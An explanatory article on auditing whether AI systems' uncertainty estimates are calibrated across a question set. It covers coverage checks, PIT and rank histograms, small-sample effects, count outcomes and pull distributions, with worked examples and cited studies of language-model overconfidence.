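# Checking whether AI uncertainty estimates are calibrated across a whole question set

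## Why uncertainty has to be judged over many questions

A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a question instead of naming a single answer. Weather services have issued such forecasts for decades, central banks publish them for inflation, and language models produce them when a user asks for a range or a confidence level. Together, the probabilities a system assigns for one question form its *predictive distribution*. The *outcome* is the true answer, as later observed or established. A system is *calibrated* if outcomes are "indistinguishable from random draws from the predictive distributions" (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026, *Hierarchies of Calibration*).

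The difficulty is that each question pairs a whole distribution with a single number, and the number almost never proves the distribution wrong.

### One forecast, one outcome

Suppose a system has to predict how many electric cars a country will register next month. It answers with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000. The *mean* is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The *standard deviation* measures spread and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. In a normal distribution, about 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean.

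The *cumulative distribution function* gives the probability of a given value or anything lower. Here it is 0.5 at 10,000 and 0.95 at about 11,645. A *quantile* is the value at which the function reaches a given probability, so the 5% quantile is about 8,355 and the 95% quantile is about 11,645. The central 90% interval runs between them.

Now the month ends with 11,900 registrations, which is outside the 90% interval and 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. This miss proves little, because an outcome at least this far from the mean in either direction would occur about 6% of the time even if the stated distribution were exactly right. Only an outcome that the distribution made practically impossible, such as 20,000 registrations, would refute it outright. An outcome inside the interval would prove just as little, since an interval from zero to a million would also have contained it.

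A single question provides only weak evidence of whether a system is calibrated. If two systems both state 90% intervals, their *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside those intervals, might be 90% for a calibrated system and 75% for an *overconfident* one, meaning one whose distributions are too narrow for the outcomes. (The 75% figure is realistic. GPT-5.4 reached 75.3% on *QuantSightBench* (2026), a numerical forecasting benchmark on which none of eleven models attained the 90% target.) On one question, the overconfident system is only 2.5 times as likely to miss as the calibrated one, and about 0.83 times as likely to hit. Over 300 independent questions, however, the calibrated system should score about 270 hits, with a standard deviation of about 5, and the overconfident one about 225, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

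Pooling is also necessary because an auditor cannot compare a forecast with the true distribution behind the outcome. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) point out in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* that this distribution stays unobserved even after the fact and may change from one occasion to the next. The auditor can instead collect many forecasts and check whether the outcomes fell where the stated probabilities implied.

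*Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) retells an example from the statistician Philip Dawid, in which a Chicago forecaster issued 2,820 twelve-hour rain forecasts between 1972 and 1976. Rain on a day given a 10% chance doesn't show that the forecast was bad. A sensible check is to take all the days given a 10% chance, count how often it rained, and do the same for 20%, 30% and so on. By that check the forecaster was clearly well calibrated, which no single day could have shown.

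### The forms in which AI systems give uncertainty

The checks an auditor can run depend on the kind of forecast the system provides. *Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) covers several kinds: a probability for a yes-or-no event, a mean, a mean with a variance (the square of the standard deviation), an interval at fixed odds, and a complete distribution. With intervals at odds of 99 to 1, the auditor can check only whether at least 99% of outcomes fall inside. With a mean and a standard deviation, the auditor can measure each error in units of the stated standard deviation. A complete distribution allows both of these checks and others.

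With language models, evaluators also have to choose how to get an uncertainty estimate. The obvious way is to ask the model for an interval, a few quantiles, or a mean and a standard deviation, as they might ask a human forecaster.

Another way to get a forecast is to ask the model the same question many times and use the spread of its answers. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, describe how to turn these samples into an interval by fixing the temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's output is), collecting the answers, and taking their quantiles. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) treats the samples as the model's predictive distribution, and trains a separate predictor to recover its quantiles from the model's internal activity instead of by repeated sampling. A small sample adds its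 own error. Even if ten samples come from exactly the right distribution, the outcome has a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside their range, because it is equally likely to take any of the eleven positions relative to the sorted samples, and two of those are beyond the ends.

Token probabilities are a more direct way to measure a model's uncertainty. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every candidate token before it picks one. If the answer has to be a whole number, the probabilities for the first token can be used as a distribution over answers.

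Finally, some uncertainty estimates come from ensembles. Meteorologists run one weather model from many slightly different starting conditions. Machine-learning engineers train several networks, or query several models, and treat the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. This measure is unreliable when members share a blind spot, because they will agree on a wrong answer.

### The same model can give conflicting answers

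These methods do not all recover the same underlying distribution. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini 500 test questions with order-of-magnitude answers, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The 90% intervals the model stated covered 63% of the true answers, while 90% intervals derived from its first-token probabilities covered 85%. At a 99% target, coverage was 64% and 90%, respectively. An auditor checking the 90% level would therefore have found severe miscalibration using the stated intervals but fairly mild miscalibration using the token probabilities.

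A model's answers over repeated calls can differ even more sharply from the probabilities it states. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose option A with probability 70% and option B with probability 30%. It chose A in all 200 separate calls, but when asked for the distribution in a single call, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. They also tested 100 items from American opinion surveys, using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance from the real survey results was 0.22 for a single description from the model and 0.46 for the pooled answers of simulated respondents.

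In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) traced a similar failure to the output probabilities themselves. When asked to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct assigned heads a probability of 67.8%. Changing the sampling settings can therefore fix only part of the error. Larger untrained models did no better on the distributions tested.

These experiments give the model a distribution or ask it about a population of people. Uncertainty about a single unknown quantity may behave differently, so the results do not establish which method suits forecasting. But they do show that the spread of a model's repeated answers need not match the uncertainty it would state.

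Stated confidence is sometimes less well calibrated than token probability. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compares the two on a multiple-choice test, using the average gap between confidence and the actual share of correct answers. In African languages, the gap was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, while in English the gaps were about equal.

The token probability of an answer depends on the text that comes before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answer fixed and changed only the preceding text. Average token-based confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed which score was better calibrated, the model's stated confidence or its token-based confidence.

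The finding "this model is overconfident" is incomplete unless the auditor reports which form of uncertainty they tested and how they obtained it, including the prompt.

### Calibrated, accurate, sharp

Calibration is easy to confuse with accuracy, which is how close a system's best guess comes to the outcome. A system can be accurate but far too confident, for example if its guesses are typically off by 1% but its 90% intervals extend only 0.1% either way. It can also be perfectly calibrated despite poor guesses if its intervals are suitably wide.

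*Sharpness* is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. Unlike calibration, it can be measured before any outcomes are known. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, use a simulation to show why calibration without sharpness is worth little. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. μ can be thought of as the current state of the atmosphere. The computer then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1.

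The ideal forecaster sees μ and issues that second distribution. The "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run historical distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2 (the variance of μ plus the variance around it).

| | Ideal | Climatological |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 50% intervals | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Average width of 90% intervals | 3.29 | 4.65 |
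| Average penalty (continuous ranked probability score) | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The two forecasters do equally well on coverage, but the climatological forecaster can't help anyone who wants to know whether tomorrow will differ from the average day. Similarly, an AI system that answered every question about a share price with the historical spread of price changes would pass a coverage check as long as the future resembled the past, but it would give an investor no new information. Sharpness alone is no better, since any system can be sharp by stating absurdly narrow intervals. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose that forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration.

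A *proper scoring rule* combines both qualities into one number. It assigns a penalty to each pair of predictive distribution and outcome so that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting its true beliefs. The table uses the continuous ranked probability score, $\int (F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\})^2\,dx$, where $F$ is the predicted cumulative distribution function, $y$ is the outcome, and the second term jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. For a single-number forecast, it reduces to the absolute error. The score separates the two forecasters that coverage could not, but it doesn't show what is wrong with a forecast. Two forecasters with distorted distributions in the same simulation averaged 0.61 and 0.63, better than the climatological forecaster, whose only fault was vagueness. The same problem appears with the GPT-4o-mini intervals, which Epstein and colleagues scored with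 a rule that adds the interval's width to a penalty for misses. At the 90% level, switching from stated to token-based intervals raised coverage from 63% to 85% but worsened the average penalty from 27.9 to 33.3. Someone who saw only the penalties would prefer the stated intervals and not learn that they were far too narrow.

### Where the method comes from

Ronald Fisher introduced the underlying mathematics, which predates forecast evaluation, in the 1932 edition of *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*. When a number is drawn from a known continuous distribution, its cumulative probability under that distribution is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the car example, the outcome of 11,900 becomes 0.97, its *PIT value* (for probability integral transform). For a calibrated system, a histogram of these values over a whole question set should be roughly flat. The transform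 lets an auditor pool unlike questions, such as those about car registrations and rainfall, by putting their outcomes on the same scale.

*Remarks on a Multivariate Transformation* (Rosenblatt, 1952) extended the idea to several quantities that depend on one another. The method transforms the first quantity using its own cumulative distribution function, the second using its distribution function given the first, and so on. The transformed values are then independent as well as uniform, and Rosenblatt proposed using them to test whether data came from a hypothesised distribution.

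Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, studied forecasters themselves and called the approach "prequential". Its central principle, as Dawid and Vovk later formulated it, is that any criterion for judging a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that followed. This excludes, for example, a criterion that requires knowing what the forecaster would have predicted had earlier outcomes been different. An auditor can therefore assess a system without knowing how it works inside, which helps when the system is a language model behind a commercial interface. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls the idea "a rather vague principle".

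Diebold and colleagues brought the transform into economics, where banks had begun to issue distributions for the value of their portfolios. They proved that correct one-step-ahead forecasts give independent, uniform PIT values. They also showed that users with different loss functions can disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better, but that no other forecast serves any of them better than the correct one. In practice, they preferred histograms to statistical tests alone because a failed test gives "no guidance as to why".

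In 2007, Gneiting and colleagues also required forecasts to be sharp, after the ideal and climatological forecasters both produced nearly flat histograms in their simulation. They tested their approach on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind energy centre on the border of Oregon and Washington. The 90% intervals from three competing methods covered between 88.4% and 90.4% of outcomes, so coverage alone could hardly have shown which method was best.

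## PIT histograms and what their shapes mean

A coverage check counts how many outcomes fell inside an interval, but it ignores where inside or outside they fell. A PIT histogram keeps that information. If $F$ is the predicted cumulative distribution function for a question and $y$ is the outcome, the PIT value is

$$u = F(y).$$

A PIT value of 0.5 means the outcome landed on the predicted median, and 0.03 means it landed near the bottom of the predicted range. The auditor computes one value per question, divides the scale from 0 to 1 into equal bins, and counts the values in each bin.

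### Why a calibrated system gives a flat histogram

Suppose the forecast is right, so that the outcome $Y$ really does follow $F$. Suppose also that $F$ is continuous and strictly increasing. It then has an inverse, $F^{-1}$, which turns a probability back into the corresponding quantile. For any $u$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(F(Y) \le u) = P(Y \le F^{-1}(u)) = F(F^{-1}(u)) = u.$$

The first step works because applying an increasing function to both sides of an inequality preserves it. The second step follows from the definition of $F$. PIT values should therefore be uniform, with 10% at most 0.1, 20% at most 0.2, and so on. Flat stretches in $F$ don't affect this result because outcomes land on them with probability zero.

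The result does not depend on $F$, so every correct forecast has a uniformly distributed PIT value, whatever the forecast's units or shape. A pool of uniform values is also uniform, so an auditor can pool questions that each have a different $F$.

Resin and colleagues show that the converse also holds for a single fixed $F$ and a continuous outcome, so if $F(Y)$ is uniform, then $Y$ must follow $F$. The converse need not hold for a pool of different forecasts, because faults on some questions can cancel faults on others.

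### Six questions worked through

Take six unrelated questions that a system answered with normal distributions.

| Predicted mean | Predicted standard deviation | Outcome | PIT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 63 | 0.903 |
| 200 | 20 | 150 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | 0.691 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,210 | 0.982 |
| 30 | 5 | 24 | 0.115 |
| 12 | 4 | 11.2 | 0.421 |

In the first row, the outcome is 13 above the mean, or 1.3 standard deviations, and a normal distribution has 90.3% of its probability below that point. The fourth row has the largest raw error, 210, but the outcome in the second row was more surprising because the system had given only a 0.6% chance to a value of 150 or less.

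With ten bins, the lowest bin holds one value (0.006) and the highest holds two (0.903 and 0.982). A calibrated system would put 1.2 of its six outcomes in these two bins on average. Three is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated system would put three or more there about 10% of the time.

### The catalogue of shapes

For one question, let $f$ be the density (the probability per unit of the outcome) that the system predicted, and $g$ the true density. The density of the PIT value at $u = F(y)$ is then $g(y)/f(y)$. Averaging this ratio over the questions at each $u$ gives the expected histogram, so the bars are high where outcomes occur more often than the system predicted and low where they occur less often.

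For each of four faults, the next table gives the percentage of outcomes that would fall in each tenth of the PIT scale over a very large question set. A calibrated system would have 10% in each tenth.

| Fault | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal forecasts that should have been 1.5 times as wide | 19.6 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 19.6 |
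| Normal forecasts 1.5 times too wide | 2.7 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 13.6 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 13.6 | 11.2 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Normal forecasts centred half a standard deviation too low | 3.7 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 8.3 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 12.4 | 14.9 | 21.7 |
| A 10% chance of extremely high values left out | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 19 |

Distributions that are too narrow produce a U-shaped histogram. Too many outcomes land in the tails, so the outer tenths hold almost twice their share and the middle tenths only two-thirds of theirs. The system's 80% intervals, which run from the second tenth through the ninth, would contain only about 61% of outcomes. Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, warned that forecasts that are too high on some questions and too low on others can also produce a U.

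Distributions that are too wide produce a hump, because the outcomes cluster around the predicted median. Meteorologists call this fault overdispersion and the opposite fault, distributions that are too narrow, underdispersion.

The histogram slopes when forecasts tend to be too low or too high. If the bars rise to the right, the forecasts are too low, because outcomes tend to exceed them; if the bars rise to the left, the forecasts are too high. This is easy to get backwards, because taller bars on the right can look like a sign that the system predicts high values.

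A single heavy edge means that one tail is missing or too thin. For example, a system that forecasts how long building projects will take might describe ordinary delays perfectly but ignore a one-in-ten chance that funding collapses and pushes completion far beyond anything it predicted. The other 90% of projects spread evenly over the ten bins, and the collapsed projects all land in the last one, which leaves nine level bars and one tall one. Moving every forecast upwards would fix a sloped histogram, but here it would make the forecasts for ordinary projects worse.

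Isolated spikes usually come from rounding. If a system predicts a central bank's interest rate with a mean of 4.25% and the bank sets exactly 4.25%, the PIT value is 0.5 whatever standard deviation the system stated. A question set with many such cases will have a spike at 0.5. In a ten-bin histogram, 0.5 is the border between two bins, so the bin in which the spike appears depends on the software's convention. The spike may be a fault of the calculation rather than the forecast, because a rate that moves in quarter-point steps doesn't have a continuous distribution.

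The mean and variance of the PIT values help summarize a histogram's shape. For uniform values, the mean is 1/2 and the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. In the table's first row, the mean would still be 1/2 but the variance would be about 0.122. In the third row, the mean would be about 0.64. *The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, a tutorial for the Python package scores, uses both numbers on simulated forecasters with a known shift or a known error in width. Even for its perfectly calibrated forecaster, with 10,000 outcomes and 20 bins, the bars ranged from 4.70% to 5.42% of outcomes, against an ideal of 5%.

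Real histograms often mix these shapes. *A Bayesian cohort component projection model to estimate adult populations* (2021) compares projected county populations by age group with counts from a 2019 census. Its histogram has a raised middle, which suggests the distributions were somewhat too wide. Very few values fall near 1, which suggests the upper limits were set needlessly high. If a system's distributions are both shifted and too narrow, one arm of the U is taller than the other.

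A single calibration score leaves out most of the information in a PIT histogram's shape. *TORNADO* (2026) compares several AI models that predict the motion of a turbulent fluid, each by producing 16 possible futures. Two of the models had similar calibration errors, but one had a bell-shaped PIT histogram, which meant its distributions needed to be narrower, while the other had a U-shaped one, which meant its distributions needed to be wider.

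### When the system states only a few quantiles

All of this assumes that the auditor has the complete function $F$. A language model asked for its 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles supplies only five points on it. These are enough to sort outcomes into six groups, which should hold 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the outcomes. To draw the groups as bars, the auditor has to divide each share by the width of its group, or even a calibrated system's histogram will have a hump. For quantile forecasts, the `get_pit_histogram` function in the R package scoringutils defaults to one bin for each available quantile.

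The alternative is to fill in the distribution between the given quantiles. In the earlier car example, the median is 10,000 registrations and the 75% quantile is about 10,674. For an outcome of 10,300, a straight line between these points gives a PIT value of 0.611, close to the 0.618 that the full normal distribution would give. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) likewise converts quantile forecasts into complete distribution functions before computing PIT values, then summarises the values by their entropy, which is highest when the histogram is flat.

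Interpolation works between the stated quantiles, but the forecast doesn't show how probability is distributed beyond the outermost ones, so any PIT value there depends on a tail that the auditor made up. For example, the scores package sets the cumulative distribution function to 1 for outcomes above the highest point supplied, and prints a warning. Many such outcomes would form a spike at the right-hand edge of the histogram. If outcomes exceeded the top quantile too often, the spike would be evidence of that, but its exact position would mean nothing. A histogram with six unequal bars is less attractive than a smooth one, but it contains only what the system stated.

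### Forecasts made of samples

If the forecast is a set of $S$ samples, such as ten answers from repeated calls to a language model, the obvious PIT value is the share of samples at or below the outcome. The population study used this formula, which causes little distortion when there are thousands of samples. But with ten samples, the value can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A histogram with ten bins then has to hold eleven possible values, so one bin gets two of them.

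Ranks avoid the problem. The auditor sorts the samples together with the outcome and notes the outcome's position, from 1 (below every sample) to $S+1$ (above every sample). If the system is calibrated, the outcome and the samples are $S+1$ independent draws from the same distribution. Nothing distinguishes the outcome from the others, so it is equally likely to occupy any position. A histogram of the positions over many questions, called a *rank histogram* or Talagrand diagram, should therefore be flat, and its shapes have the same meanings as those of a PIT histogram. Three groups of meteorologists proposed it independently in 1996 and 1997. (The argument needs fresh samples for each question. Reusing one set makes the ranks depend on one another.)

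Language models complicate this because they often give the same answer in several samples. Suppose two of ten samples are below 100, five are exactly 100 and three are above, and the outcome is 100. The outcome could take any position from 3 to 8. The auditor should pick one of these six at random, since always taking the lowest or the highest would make the histogram slope even if the forecasts were calibrated.

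The number of ranks is also an awkward number of bins. Ten samples give eleven ranks, and eleven is prime, so the ranks can't be merged into fewer equal groups. Heinrich (2020), in *On the number of bins in a rank histogram*, solves this by replacing each rank $r$ with

$$\tilde r = \frac{r - 1 + U}{S+1},$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This spreads each rank evenly over its own stretch of the scale, so the auditor can then choose any number of bins. It also makes it possible to compare two systems that produced different numbers of samples.

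### The finite-sample trap

Small samples can make honest systems look overconfident. The 2 in 11 chance of a miss in the earlier ten-sample example is one case of a general rule: the range from the lowest to the highest of $S$ honest samples covers a new draw with probability

$$\frac{S-1}{S+1}.$$

If a model is calibrated, the range of ten sampled answers to a question should contain the true value about 82% of the time. An auditor who expects the range to contain nearly every true value could therefore mistake 82% coverage for miscalibration. The range becomes a 90% interval with 19 samples and a 99% interval with 199.

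Knowing the right target makes real faults easier to see. *Spatially adaptive post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature* (2013) uses the formula's value of 90.5% as the target coverage for the range of its 20-member weather ensemble. The raw ensemble covered 30.4% of the observed temperatures, a gap of 60 points that no correction for sample size could explain.

Taking quantiles of the samples instead of their full range doesn't remove the problem. If the quantiles are computed by linear interpolation between the sorted samples, as is common, a central interval at level $c$ from $S$ samples covers a new draw about $c(S-1)/(S+1)$ of the time. 90% intervals from 16 samples should therefore cover only about 80%. *Generative Atmospheric Super-Resolution from Heterogeneous In Situ Observations through Composable Interfaces* (2026) reports intervals of this kind, so it treats 90% as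 a reference for large ensembles and uses coverage mainly to compare its configurations.

*PathFM* (2026), which presents an AI model for forecasting time series, shows how much the number of samples can affect coverage. Going from 32 to 1,024 samples raised the coverage of 80% intervals by 4 percentage points over 100 forecasting tasks, with no change to the model. If the intervals used linear interpolation, perfectly calibrated forecasts would have gained nearly 5 points, from about 75% to 80%, so the larger sample could explain the whole improvement. But sample size can't explain why the 90% intervals covered only 86.5% of outcomes with 512 samples, when they should have covered about 89.6%. Most of that gap must be a real fault in the forecasts.

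If a system estimates the chance of an event such as a drought by the share of its samples that contain one, a small sample will also scatter those estimates widely around the true chance. In an example from *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026), 90% of the probabilities issued from ten samples were between 10% and 60%, while the corresponding event frequencies ran from 27% to 34%. With 100 samples, the issued probabilities ran from 19% to 41% and the frequencies from 23% to 36%. A reader who took a ten-sample forecast of 60% at face value would have greatly overestimated the chance of the event, even though the samples may have come from the right distribution.

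In the terms of Resin and colleagues, a finite set of samples from a calibrated process forms a distribution that is not itself calibrated. An auditor therefore has to decide whether to test the distribution or the process. Someone who will act directly on a ten-sample forecast should test the distribution, including its overly narrow intervals. Someone who wants to know whether the model's underlying process is calibrated should use ranks. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) uses ranks and measures how far they are from evenly spread. For samples from a calibrated process, the expected histogram is at distance zero, however many samples there are.

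### Whole-number outcomes

The proof of uniformity required a continuous $F$, which forecasts of counts don't have. Suppose a system predicts the number of major earthquakes in a region next year and gives 50% to none, 30% to one and 20% to two. $F$ jumps to 0.5 at zero, to 0.8 at one and to 1 at two, so $u = F(y)$ can only be 0.5, 0.8 or 1. Even if the forecast is perfect, the lower half of the histogram will stay almost empty, and the system will seem to predict too few earthquakes.

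The *randomised PIT* fills in the jump. Writing $F(y-)$ for the probability of values strictly below the outcome, it is

$$u = F(y-) + U\,(F(y) - F(y-)),$$

where $U$ is again a random number between 0 and 1. If one earthquake occurs, $u$ falls at random between 0.5 and 0.8. The result is uniform for a correct forecast because each possible count has a stretch of the scale exactly as long as its probability. Outcomes reach the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8 in 30% of cases and then spread evenly over it.

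The drawback is that two auditors with the same data will get slightly different histograms. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, proposed a version without randomisation, and applied their tools to patent data and to counts of larynx cancer in Germany. Instead of choosing one point in the stretch, the auditor spreads the question's weight evenly over all of it. The single earthquake would add a third of a count to each of the bins 0.5–0.6, 0.6–0.7 and 0.7–0.8. Formally, each question contributes the function

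$$F^{(i)}(u) = \begin{cases} 0 & u \le F_i(y_i-) \\ \dfrac{u - F_i(y_i-)}{F_i(y_i) - F_i(y_i-)} & F_i(y_i-) < u < F_i(y_i) \\ 1 & u \ge F_i(y_i). \end{cases}$$

The auditor averages these functions over all questions to get $\bar F$. *Latent Gaussian Count Time Series* (2018) gives the height of bar $h$ as $\bar F(h/H) - \bar F((h-1)/H)$, where $H$ is the number of bins. The bars no longer count whole questions, so a test designed for ordinary counts will misjudge how much they should vary by chance. Both versions also lose detail when the jumps are large. If a system gives 50% to a count of zero, no histogram can show whether outcomes in the lower half of the scale fell where they should have.

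Distributions that are partly continuous need the same treatment. The scores tutorial includes a simulation in which every negative outcome becomes zero, similar to rainfall, which has a continuous range of amounts but also many dry days. With the ordinary formula, a perfectly calibrated forecaster appeared to predict values that were too low, and about 19% of outcomes fell in the top tenth. Spreading the PIT values for zeros across the jump in the cumulative distribution made the histogram flat again. The false heavy edge is as tall as the one from the missing funding collapses, so an auditor should rule out jumps before blaming the forecaster. The R package scoringutils also offers a randomised option for whole-number outcomes in *pit_histogram_sample* (2025), which repeats the randomisation 30 times in its example.

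### Bins or a cumulative plot

The number of bins can determine whether a system is judged calibrated. Gneiting and colleagues found 10 or 20 bins generally adequate, but their simulation had 10,000 outcomes. Heinrich studied sets of fewer than 200. He had more than 15 statisticians label 432 histograms as uniform or not, and used their labels to estimate how uneven a histogram must look before an expert rejects it. From this he calculated that an expert will wrongly reject a calibrated system more than a third of the time when there are 100 outcomes and more than 9 bins, or 60 outcomes and more than 6 bins. These figures are approximate, because even the best threshold disagreed with the statisticians' labels in 20% of cases and ignored whether the unevenness formed a recognisable U or slope. They still imply that an audit of 100 questions should use fewer bins than many plotting programs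 would supply.

Too many bins can hide a pattern even in a large set. Flanagan, Kasha and colleagues (2026), in *Two-stage residual learning for calibrated uncertainty in solar irradiance forecasts*, sorted about 16,000 outcomes into 1,000 bins. Each bin should hold about 16 outcomes, with a standard deviation of about 4, so chance moves a typical bar by a quarter of its height. With 20 bins, chance would move it by about 3%. They compared the histograms with a flat one using a chi-square test, which adds up the bars' squared departures from their expected height. Shuffling the bars wouldn't change the result, so the test can show that a histogram is uneven but not whether it slopes or is U-shaped.

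A cumulative plot needs no bins. The auditor sorts the PIT values and plots, for every $u$ from 0 to 1, the share of values at or below $u$. A calibrated system follows the diagonal. The curve is steep where the histogram would be high, so each shape has a counterpart:

| Histogram | Cumulative plot |
|---|---|
| U | Steep at both ends and shallow in the middle: above the diagonal on the left, below it on the right |
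| Hump | A slanted S: below the diagonal on the left, above it on the right |
| Slope rising to the right | Below the diagonal throughout |
| Heavy right edge | Falls steadily further below the diagonal, then climbs back at the end |

*Comparison of Stochastic Claims Reserving Models in Insurance* (2015) uses both displays to judge forecasts of insurers' future payments. The coverage of the central 90% intervals, meaning the share of outcomes that fall inside them, is the curve's height at 0.95 minus its height at 0.05.

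Gneiting and colleagues recommend the cumulative plot for small sets with pronounced faults and the histogram for large sets with slight ones. In a large set, the cumulative curve lies so close to the diagonal that small faults are hard to see. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications* (2021) addresses this by plotting only the difference from the diagonal, on a magnified scale. It also gives an example in which the same sample stays within the limits expected by chance when the histogram has 20 bins but exceeds them when it has 50. For an AI audit with a few hundred questions, it makes sense to draw a histogram with few bins to see the shape and a cumulative plot to check that the shape doesn't depend on the bins.

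### Teaching a network to read the histogram

Combinations of faults may be harder to recognise than the simple shapes. In *Automatic Miscalibration Diagnosis* (2024), Podsztavek, Jordan and colleagues trained a small neural network, which they call an interpreter, to infer from a histogram the distribution of outcomes that could have produced it. PIT values don't change if the forecast and the outcome are shifted or stretched together, so the researchers could fix the forecast at a standard normal distribution and vary only the outcomes.

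Each training example used a 20-bin histogram computed from 10,000 outcomes, which were drawn from a mixture of two normal distributions with random widths, weights and separation. The network had a single hidden layer of 16 neurons and output a mixture of five normal distributions. Training reduced the distance between this mixture and the true distribution of the outcomes.

In a first test, the outcomes clustered around two separate values, but the forecasting model could only produce a single bell curve. The interpreter recovered the two peaks, which few people would have inferred from the histogram. On two standard datasets, one about song release years and the other about protein structure, it indicated that the outcomes were skewed to the right. Podsztavek and colleagues then replaced the bell-curve forecasts with more flexible ones. The average penalty (continuous ranked probability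 score) fell from 4.32 to 4.04 for songs and from 2.34 to 1.94 for proteins. On a third dataset, about a power plant, the histogram was already nearly flat, and the penalty fell only from 2.18 to 2.09.

The improvement is weaker evidence for the interpreter than it seems, because the replacement was a general-purpose mixture of five normal distributions, which would probably have helped whatever the diagnosis. The interpreter was also trained on histograms of 10,000 values each. A histogram from a few hundred forecasting questions has far more random noise, which the interpreter could easily mistake for structure. Finally, the interpreter assumes that outcomes have the same distribution relative to the forecast on every question. If a language model is too confident about elections and too cautious about the weather, the interpreter will return a compromise that describes neither.

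## Pull distributions: errors measured in units of stated uncertainty

A PIT value depends on the whole predictive distribution, but many systems state only a best guess and a standard deviation. That is enough to compute a *pull*. If a system predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the outcome is $y$, the pull is

$$z = \frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

In the car example, the outcome of 11,900 registrations has a pull of 1.9. Statisticians call the same quantity a z-score.

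The term "pull" comes from particle physics. *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Pulls* (Demortier and Lyons, 2008), a note first written for the CDF experiment at Fermilab, explains several ways to define a "pull" or "stretch". It covers the use of pulls in fitting parameters and testing hypotheses, and describes simulations that show how they should behave in small samples. Physicists often reverse the subtraction, taking prediction minus outcome. This changes the sign of the mean pull but not the spread, so a reader has to check the convention before concluding that forecasts were too low.

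If each outcome follows its predictive distribution, the pulls have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the predicted mean centres them on zero, and dividing by the predicted standard deviation gives them all the same spread. This holds for any distribution with a finite standard deviation, so an auditor can pool pulls across questions, as with PIT values.

### Mean, width, skew and tails

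The mean of the pulls measures how far the forecasts tend to be too high or too low. If it is 0.5, outcomes land half a stated standard deviation above the forecasts on average.

The standard deviation of the pulls over a question set is the *pull width*. A width of 1.5 means the system should have stated standard deviations about 1.5 times as large, and a width of 0.5 means it could have halved them. A U-shaped PIT histogram also indicates overconfidence, but it doesn't directly show how much larger the stated standard deviations should have been.

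Skew means the large pulls fall mostly on one side. Suppose a system predicts when building projects will finish and gives symmetric distributions. Many projects finish slightly earlier than predicted, and a few finish years later. The early finishes can offset the overruns so that the mean pull is zero, but the pulls will still have a long tail on the right.

Heavy tails mean that a few outcomes are much further from the forecast than the stated uncertainty allows. The forum post *Use Normal Predictions* contains a forecast of Joe Biden's share of the popular vote in 2020, with a mean of 54% and a standard deviation of 3%. He received 52%, a pull of about −0.7. But as a commenter pointed out, he could have died before the election and been taken off the ballot. A share of zero would have given a pull of −18. Adding one such pull to 99 pulls with a width of 1 would raise the width to about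 2. An auditor who looked only at the width would recommend doubling all 100 intervals, even though 99 of them were fine.

### How pulls relate to PIT values

For a normal forecast, the cumulative probability of the outcome is $F(y) = \Phi((y-\mu)/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Inverting $\Phi$ gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(F(y)) = \frac{y-\mu}{\sigma} = z.$$

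The pull is therefore the PIT value passed through the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A PIT value of 0.903 becomes a pull of 1.3. The conversion spreads out the extremes, which a PIT histogram compresses. PIT values of 0.99 and 0.99999 fall in the same bar, but their pulls are 2.3 and 4.3.

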